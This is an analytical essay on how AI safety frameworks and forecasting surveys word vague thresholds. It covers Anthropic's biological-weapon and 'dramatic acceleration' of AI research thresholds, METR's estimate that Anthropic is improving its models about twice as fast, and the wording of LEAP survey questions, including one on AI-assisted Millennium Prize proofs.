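A company can clarify a vague threshold by describing the situation it is worried about, as Anthropic did in May 2026 for part of its policy. The policy has separate thresholds for known and new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In April, the threshold for new kinds covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", with expert-backed teams as an example. The current version covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced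 team could use such a model to do work, from design through to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

Anthropic pins down several of the terms in footnotes:

- A well-resourced team could be one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes.
- "A small number" of specialists could mean hundreds.
- "Otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
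- The harm has to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

This definition is much easier to argue about than "significantly help", because an expert can say whether a particular job still needs one of those few hundred people. It is still somewhat vague because it doesn't give a success rate. A team that "could" do the work might have a 10% or a 90% chance of succeeding, and the previous section showed how much a success rate can change a measurement.

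The rewrite also raised the threshold in one respect, because a model must be more capable to replace a specialist than to help significantly. It lowered the threshold in another, because the April version had required potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The only reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

The change in wording has mattered in practice. In August, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarised Anthropic's position in its latest risk report, which was that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Under the April wording, that possible uplift would have counted heavily towards meeting the threshold, although the models would also have had to help with weapons far worse than COVID-19.

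A threshold that describes a specific case can also be too narrow. thezvi called the scarce specialist a reasonable main scenario but worried that Anthropic would now look only at that path. For example, a model might make an existing team of experts ten times faster without replacing any of them. Most people would call that significant help, but it could fall outside the description.

OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks, "Critical", also describes a case. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had met this threshold. The company says that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can without human direction find new weaknesses in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to attack them. "Many" and "well-protected" are vague, but a tester can observe whether a human had to step in.

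Anthropic kept "significantly help" in its threshold for known kinds of weapon. It also uses "significantly" in its standard for adequate safeguards, where it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". So when safeguards are needed and whether they are good enough both partly depend on the same undefined word. Anthropic was more specific about AI that speeds up AI research, where it replaced "dramatic" with a factor of two.

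### Defining the harm in numbers

California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their frameworks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon.

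These numbers exclude an incident that killed or injured 40 people and did $900 million of damage. Without such a definition, "catastrophic" can cover a very wide range. COVID-19, which Anthropic uses as its yardstick for new weapons, has caused more than seven million recorded deaths, at least 140,000 times California's figure.

But the numbers measure the harm, not how much the AI helped, which is what the thresholds in the table are about. To describe the help, the legislators still relied on "material" and "materially", which is Amazon's word for uplift. They also excluded information that is publicly available in "substantially similar" form from a source other than an AI model of this general type. This adds another baseline, the information publicly available today without other AI models, and "substantially" is itself a vague term of magnitude.

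Companies keep the legal definition of catastrophic risk separate from their own. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, to separate documents. In its proposals for new rules, Anthropic (2026) nevertheless recommended a definition in line with California's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the law's definition, while OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

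### The case for leaving room for judgment

A company could set a numerical threshold for the help a model gives, or for the risk itself. For example, it could promise stronger safeguards for any model that doubles a novice's chance of success, or that adds more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Companies haven't done this, for good reasons.

Nobody can estimate such risks closely enough to set a meaningful numerical limit. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report put the chance that a given threat actor attempts to make a new weapon of this kind at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that the weapon is then used at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the low ends gives one in 200,000 and the high ends one in 500, a 400-fold range. thezvi thought some of these figures were much too low, and using higher ones as the upper estimates would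 widen the range. A limit inside that range would look more exact than it is, because whether a model had passed it would depend on whose guesses the company used.

Precise rules can also go out of date or push people towards the wrong work. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required testing every three months. In its review of the first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late, which broke the rule but allowed better testing. It later extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. The first policy also required a safety margin defined as a sixfold increase in scale, but the company found that its methods couldn't predict that far ahead with any confidence. Models also outgrow fixed tests. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register gains in capability.

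Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain, but they object that outsiders can't check commitments worded this way. Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although they note that it's unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies a motive, besides the scientific reasons, to write "significantly" rather than "twofold", because it's hard to prove that a company broke a rule about significance.

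The people who make this judgment are also under pressure to release the model. thezvi argues that companies should honour a threshold as written even when they think a crossing "should not count", because in the rush before a launch they can always find a reason. thezvi would still let companies loosen a rule on good evidence, since they would not dare to write strict rules if they could never relax them. The bar for a change should be higher than it is now, especially when a decision is pending.

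Anthropic recognises part of this problem. It writes that one company's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether a developer's arguments are adequate. In April 2026, its trustees gained the power to request an outside review of its risk reports, but they had not used it by the time of the August report.

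The case for relying on judgment is strongest for the size of the help, because it is hard to measure and its importance depends on the harm. The case is much weaker for the other parts of the threshold. A company doesn't need better science to specify the baseline, the kind of person being helped, and how long that person has to work. Anthropic's 2025 threshold specified all three and left to judgment only how much help was too much.

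## Has AI brought "dramatic acceleration" to AI research?

In the first week of November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. Days later, Ajeya Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company seemed to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the METR investigation she was discussing. Both she and Anthropic applied the same rule, which by then specified a number and a baseline, so the vagueness of "dramatic" can't be the only reason they disagreed.

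### How "dramatic" became a factor of two

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research and development to its safety policy in October 2024. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the threshold as covering systems that can "significantly advance AI development", and gives no figure. In March 2025 Anthropic split it into two levels, one for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research and one for AI that could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling counts improvements in algorithms as well as growth in computing power.

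The February 2026 version described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic reworded this in April because it could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic said it meant the first.

In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold again, and there are now two ways to reach it. In the first, AI models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is dramatic acceleration, which has two conditions:

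- (a) Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI help in research, and also at double the fastest extended rate it has observed without such help. "Extended" means over at least three generations of models.
- (b) It is plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, so that progress seems likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

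Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9x. Double the rate of progress is then 81x, because two normal years in a row multiply the scale by 9 × 9. Many readers would guess 18x, but that is only about 1.3 years' worth of progress:

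years of normal progress = ln(scale-up) / ln(9)

ln(18) / ln(9) = 1.3, and ln(81) / ln(9) = 2

What doubles is the growth rate of the logarithm, not the yearly multiple.

The two baselines in condition (a) settle how the threshold applies when AI is doing a great deal for research but progress would otherwise have slowed down, a question that came up in discussions of the earlier wording. Suppose that an index rose by at most 15 points a year before AI contributed much, and that without AI it would now rise by only 10. A rise of 22 points is more than double what Anthropic would expect without AI, but the July rule requires 30, double the old record. Anthropic reasons that if AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may well continue at the same pace, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to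 operationalize".

The rule still contains several vague terms: "significant AI contributions", "plausible", "substantially attributable" and "seems likely". It also doesn't specify how long the doubled rate has to last, since the three generations apply only to the old rate.

If its models crossed the threshold, Anthropic would class them as "highly capable", and any risk report on them with important redactions would need a full external review. Anthropic has committed that, if it also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

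### What rival companies would count

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement. The "High" level is defined by research labour. A model reaches it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A model can reach the "Critical" level by speeding up progress, if a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. A superhuman AI research scientist would also reach the "Critical" level.

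Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework includes a level for AI whose use has led to progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates, but it gives no figure for "substantially".

A threefold acceleration would therefore be well above Anthropic's cut-off and well below OpenAI's highest cut-off, while Google DeepMind could decide either way. OpenAI's requirement that the speed-up last for several months is useful because a single good model can make any trend look steep for a few weeks.

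### Why doubled labour does not double progress

The reading that Anthropic rejected in April, doubled productivity, would be much easier to satisfy. Cotra's post explains why.

AI progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from training models with more computing power each year. AI assistance for researchers does not directly make computing power grow faster. In Anthropic's example, computing power would still contribute 3x in an accelerated year, so algorithms would have to improve by 27x to reach 81x. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as normal.

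Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model. Speeding up labour alone by a factor L then speeds up algorithmic progress by only √L. Putting the two steps together gives:

R = (1 − a) + a × √L

Here R is the rate-of-progress factor (the new speed of progress divided by the old), and a is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms. The table shows the result for two values of a.

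| Speed-up in labour | Progress if a = 1/2 | Progress if a = 3/4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 4x | 1.5x | 1.75x |
| 9x | 2.0x | 2.5x |
| 12x | 2.2x | 2.8x |

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also estimates that a fourfold speed-up in labour makes progress about 1.75 times as fast. The formula above produces his figure when algorithms account for three quarters of progress. A single power law with an exponent of 0.4 gives almost the same result, 1.74. Any conversion of labour into progress relies on the shaky assumptions that the weights stay fixed when labour becomes abundant, that computing power grows at its old pace, and that AI speeds up all of a researcher's work, not just the easy parts.

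The formula also ignores diminishing returns. If progress runs at double speed for a year, researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner, and each new one takes more work. Companies used to offset this by hiring and by buying more computing power, but neither has sped up enough to support the new pace, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain it. For this reason Cotra raises her estimate of the labour speed-up at Anthropic from about 4–9x to about 10x, though she says substantially more or less is plausible. By 10x she means the equivalent of giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world, which would achieve much more than having ten times as many researchers.

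### What staff say about their own productivity

In one Anthropic survey, 16 staff gave estimates of how much AI had raised their productivity, ranging from 30% to 700%. These are labour speed-ups of 1.3x and 8x, which the formula converts to 1.1x and 2.4x progress when *a* = 0.75. The lowest estimate would therefore mean that AI had barely sped up progress, and the highest that Anthropic had passed its threshold.

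In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that Anthropic's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests. It added that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance of "substantial AI R&D acceleration" before full automation, which the company and its critics were arguing about by November.

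Counts of code are more exact, but they don't measure research progress. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, and warned that 8x was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. For a rough calculation, suppose that coding and everything else a researcher does matter equally, again in a Cobb-Douglas model, and that the extra code is as useful as the old. Then 8x code means √8, or 2.8x, research labour. With a at one half, that becomes about 1.3x progress, so someone could honestly describe the same change using any of these three figures.

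In October, staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, and on average they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra remarks that this is surprisingly close to her 10x figure. The agreement is weak support, because her figure is very uncertain and people are poor judges of their own speed. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

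### Where the new trend starts

Anthropic tracks its pace on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that it contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's index, whose upper end depends more on mathematics. As with Epoch AI's index, the size of any acceleration depends on the breakpoint. When Anthropic analysed Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, it tried breakpoints at the releases of different models:

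| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28x |

Both rows include the same new model. With the later breakpoint, the new trend covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The 67.4 points are what Anthropic would gain if it repeated that jump about six times in a row, and nobody had evidence in April that it would. The earlier breakpoint gives a more believable figure, but it falls just under the cut-off of 2. A company could have chosen its breakpoint to report a crossing or to avoid one.

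In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, grants that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump at Mythos with no change in pace before or after. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) But he argues that the internal models rule this out. By his account, the estimated speed-up was at least 1.5x in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7x in a later system card, and about 1.9x once recent internal models are included.

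Anthropic's official assessments changed more slowly. In June 2026 it found that it had not met the threshold. In August it reached the same conclusion but wrote that "we are less confident in this assessment", as SiliconANGLE reported. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

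In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model's ability to accelerate AI R&D as "in line with current trends". This is reassuring only if progress had not already sped up, because a model that kept up a nearly doubled pace would also be in line with current trends.

### METR's estimate

METR published the most thorough outside look at the question on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models.

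Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x. This judgment draws on everything the team saw, including evidence it could not publish.

Outsiders can follow only the part that comes from AECI. Its slope since October 2025 is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that interval implies a roughly 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted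 the data about equally well.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) rightly calls the 80% tentative. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

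Even the meaning of "80% of the acceleration" is open. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, puts the speed-up due to AI at 1.7x. There are several ways to get there or close to it:

- Dividing the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives AI a factor of 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74. Everything else contributes 2 to the power 0.2, or 1.15, and the two multiply to 2.
- Dividing the increase in a straight line gives AI 80% of the extra speed, so AI alone would take progress from 1x to 1.8x.
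- On that same straight-line split, progress without AI would now run at 1.2x. AI then makes it 2 / 1.2 = 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

The choice of method matters less than the uncertainty in the 2x figure. If the total were 1.3x or 3x and AI's share were still 80%, AI's factor under the logarithmic method would be 1.2 or 2.4, respectively.

News reports simplified these findings. Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Cotra compared the latest year with the year before, and METR's baseline is the nineteen months to October 2025. These are three different comparisons, although each gives a ratio of two. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)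 described the finding as AI itself speeding up progress by a factor of two, which omits the 20% that METR attributed to other causes.

### "May imminently meet" or already crossed

Cotra and Anthropic seem to disagree about condition (a), the doubling. Condition (b) is easier to satisfy because it requires only that the role of automation be plausible and substantial, and a best guess of 80% is surely both. Nobody in this dispute relies on the other route to the threshold, full replacement of the research staff. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D, in its summary for the model's system card.

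Condition (a) leaves room for disagreement in at least four places.

The most obvious question is whether "about twice" counts as double. Cotra takes METR's central estimate at face value. A company that waits until it has clearly observed a factor of 2 could look at 1.9x, with an interval that starts at 1.5x, and conclude that it hasn't reached 2x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) takes a position in between. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Brinsa writes that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". That seems right, because the difference between 1.97 and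 2 is far smaller than the error in either.

The condition can also be read as covering all progress or only the part due to AI. Cotra reads it as total progress, which fits the text, since it requires capabilities to improve at double the rate and AI to be a substantial cause. Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research but "not yet by a factor of 2", which sounds more like a requirement that AI alone double the rate. By METR's numbers, the total speedup is about 2x and AI's part is about 1.7x, so Anthropic is at the threshold on the first reading and below it on the second.

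The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared the new pace with the average over the whole period from March 2024, but the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended stretch. Brinsa notes that a relatively slow period before late 2025 could make the later increase look bigger. If the best stretch over three model generations was 20% faster than the average, 1.9x would become about 1.6x. The baseline could also make the increase look too small. Anthropic's engineers were already producing more code with Claude's help in 2025, so the baseline may include some acceleration by AI, and progress without that help might have been slower.

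Finally, the policy covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes. A company that fully expected to reach double the rate next month would already satisfy the condition. "May imminently meet" is weaker than a full expectation. Whether the policy's carefully defined term "dramatic acceleration" applies therefore depends on the word "may", which is undefined and could mean a probability of 20% or 80%.

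On the public evidence, Cotra's reading is closer to the wording of the policy, but Anthropic's is defensible. Under the policy, the threshold is met when Anthropic determines that it is. For anyone worried about the risk, whether the ratio is above or below 2 matters less than the direction it is moving. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, and Cotra's simple extrapolation of a compounding speed-up leads to superintelligence within a year.

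### Doubts about the estimate

METR's own ratio fell from 1.9x to 1.4x when the team included models from all developers, and this is the figure hardest to reconcile with the 2x estimate. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make some of its apparent acceleration an artefact. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make 1.4x the less trustworthy ratio. A simpler possibility is that part of Anthropic's doubling only brought it up to a pace that others had already reached, since its speed-up came more than a year after OpenAI's. Anthropic's policy refers to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" without specifying whose, so comparing the company with the fastest earlier progress anywhere could give a ratio well below 2.

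Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and indicate where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so releasing it might not settle the matter. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the work.

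There is some reason to trust METR here despite the redactions. Mowshowitz points out that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation for the finding. Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone was surprised, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this kind of speed-up for months. The newer unreleased models also lie on the steeper trend, so a temporary jump now seems less likely than it did in April.

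A more basic doubt is that METR's 2x applies only to well-specified tasks, where someone can define success and grade the result. METR also limited its description of Mythos 5.2 to such tasks, calling the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

The evidence is less impressive for another part of research, choosing what to work on. In METR's 20 November capability update, AI models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. Ramez Naam's comparison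 of benchmarks with internal use at OpenAI and Google supports the same conclusion.

All of this is compatible with a doubling on well-specified tasks. It is more relevant to the last part of condition (b), that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. If AI makes every experiment easy to run but people still have to decide which ones are worth running, their judgment becomes the bottleneck, and progress could settle at twice its old speed without speeding up again. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. A count of experiments doesn't measure whether the extra ideas are as good as the ones they would have tried anyway.

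## How do expert surveys word questions about the size of progress?

Anthropic has reworded its acceleration threshold several times since 2024. Researchers who run a forecasting survey can't reword a question after people have answered it, because the answers are forecasts about the original wording. They have to define "rapid" or "substantial" years before anyone knows what AI will be able to do.

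In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel has 339 experts, including heavily cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. The Institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

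In most questions, the Institute gives some background and a current figure, names the organization whose data will decide the outcome, and explains what it will do if those data never appear. For example, it will use Epoch AI's reports to determine the best score on FrontierMath. If there are no reports, it will consult at least three experts from outside the panel.

This works well when the quantity has an obvious numerical measure. One question concerns the share of US electricity used to train and run AI. The median expert forecast 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040, up from about 1%. Two panelists can give the same forecast of 7% even if one considers a sevenfold rise modest and the other considers it enormous. The Institute still had to define which electricity to count, and it chose the electricity used by servers specialised for AI.

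Even a numeric forecast is hard to interpret without a good baseline. The Institute told panelists that people in the US currently used generative AI in 2% of work hours, and the median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%. A later version of the underlying study put the current figure between 1.6% and 6.6%. Murphy and colleagues took the midpoint, 4.1%, and reported the forecast as roughly a fourfold rise. But the median forecast was a ninefold rise from the 2% that panelists saw, and some might have forecast more than 18% if they had seen 4.1%.

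### Slow, moderate and rapid

AI progress as a whole has no such number, so the Institute wrote three scenarios for the end of 2030, each a few paragraphs long. The table lists some of their contents.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's role | "a capable assisting technology for humans" | "an effective collaborator" | "competing with the best human minds and workers" |
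| Research | AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways | Inventions are "improvements rather than revolutions" | Years of research take "days, weeks, or months" |
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take a person eight hours | AI can do almost all of those that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Writing | "respectable short stories" | Novels that publishers would release after normal editing | A novel good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
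| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, more slowly than most people | Do it in any US home as fast as most people | Do it anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing too |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if AI is typically at least as reliable as professionals in that job and costs no more than they earned in 2025.

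Concrete tasks are much easier to picture than "rapid progress", but panelists still have to combine them into one judgment. AI could match the rapid scenario in mathematics and the slow one in kitchen tasks. The Institute acknowledged this and asked people to pick the scenario that fits best "in sum", so each panelist has to decide how much weight to give each area. People also disagreed about how capable AI is in the slow scenario. Murphy and colleagues summarised that scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels", and some respondents thought AI had already reached it. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of the survey, thought the slow scenario described something close to AGI.

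### The dispute over 23%

The Institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in a vote it plans to hold at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate. But when the Institute published the results in November 2025, it wrote of "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a vote share is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 70% or 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panelist who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" should answer 30% whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that figure.

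The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the two numbers could be. With only two outcomes, rapid or not, a panelist's expected vote share is:

V = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀

Here p is the panelist's probability of rapid progress, s₁ is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and s₀ is the share that would choose it anyway. In an example close to titotal's, p is 23%, s₁ is 85% and s₀ is 20%, and the expected share is 35%. The formula also works backwards, to find which probabilities could lie behind an answer of 23%:

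| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress is not rapid | Probability behind an answer of 23% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The Institute's original wording was right in the case shown in the first row, where everyone will agree about what happened, so the expected vote share equals the probability. People might agree that much about a volcanic eruption, an example Bouchard used, but they are unlikely to do so about scenarios they already read so differently. Averaging the percentages is also the best strategy under only some scoring rules, and few people would work that out in the middle of a long survey.

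Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, told titotal that the Institute's researchers asked about votes because people might still disagree in 2030 about which scenario had come true, so nobody could score a direct forecast of progress. Karger also trusted the panel's collective judgment more than any one member's. An author who replied to Bouchard defended the use of probabilities on similar grounds, since the panel's verdict was meant to stand in for the truth.

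By 2 December the Institute had nevertheless changed the sentence. It now reads that "the average expert thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the other findings. The new sentence describes the question accurately, but readers still can't tell which question panelists thought they were answering, and at least one superforecaster admitted to having misread it. titotal suggested asking panelists directly for the probability of each scenario, then using separate questions, which the Institute could score, to ask how the panel will vote.

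Bouchard also objected to the words "best matching". Panelists had to choose one of three scenarios, with no option for "none of these". A vote for "slow" therefore covers everything from the slow scenario down to no progress, and a vote for "rapid" covers anything closer to the rapid scenario than to the moderate one. So even if 23% were a true probability, it would not be the chance that AI writes a prize-winning novel and cures cancers by 2030. The author who replied to Bouchard accepted that the Institute should have included the qualifier when it reported the results.

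Bouchard also suspected that the slow scenario raised people's expectations, because it was the lowest option and already included a lot of progress. That is plausible, but to test it with more than one version of the question, the Institute would have to give some panelists a lowest option with less progress and compare the answers.

### Would the Riemann proof count as "substantial" assistance?

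The Institute also asked whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of these seven problems, and only one had been solved when the panel answered in 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance by the end of 2040, while a quarter of experts gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%.

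The criteria have three parts:

1. The Clay Institute must credibly report that someone has found a solution.
2. The solution must come from AI, or from people who testify that AI assisted them substantially.
3. To check "substantial", five mathematicians from the field consider the part of the solution that AI assisted. A majority must agree that it is original and important, and that it "likely could not have been produced without the AI".

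If there is no credible report from Clay, the answer is no.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, Yates (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that he found it "working with Claude". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

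The second part of the criteria is easy to meet, because Alpöge has testified to the help. The third will probably be met too, since a crucial suggestion in a proof that mathematicians had sought for 167 years is important, and it would be odd to call it unoriginal. The five mathematicians might hesitate over whether the proof "could not have been produced" without AI, because the criteria don't specify by whom or how soon. Alpöge might have found the missing idea alone in ten years. But the word "likely" and the long record of failure make the test easier to pass.

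In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance". It also wrote that the route to a rigorous human understanding would be arduous and that its evaluation was "unhurried". Readers could take this as a credible report that a solution exists, or as a report that someone has announced one.

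Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who co-wrote the LEAP paper, interpreted "solved" strictly in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He took it to mean that Clay had declared the problem solved under its own rules. Those rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. On that reading, the Riemann proof can't count before late 2028, and the wait may not have begun, because Alpöge released code without a paper.

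The word "substantially" hardly matters for an earlier proof. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, and the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts. AI seems to have solved this problem rather than assisted, so the five mathematicians would have little to decide. Quanta Magazine reported that Lean has checked this proof too. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the problem as "apparently" settled.

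AI has twice done what the question was about, but the question remains formally open. The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have announced a result, and its first deadline is the end of 2027. The answer for that deadline is probably yes if Clay's statements are enough and no if its prize rules apply. The two readings will almost certainly give the same answer for 2040.

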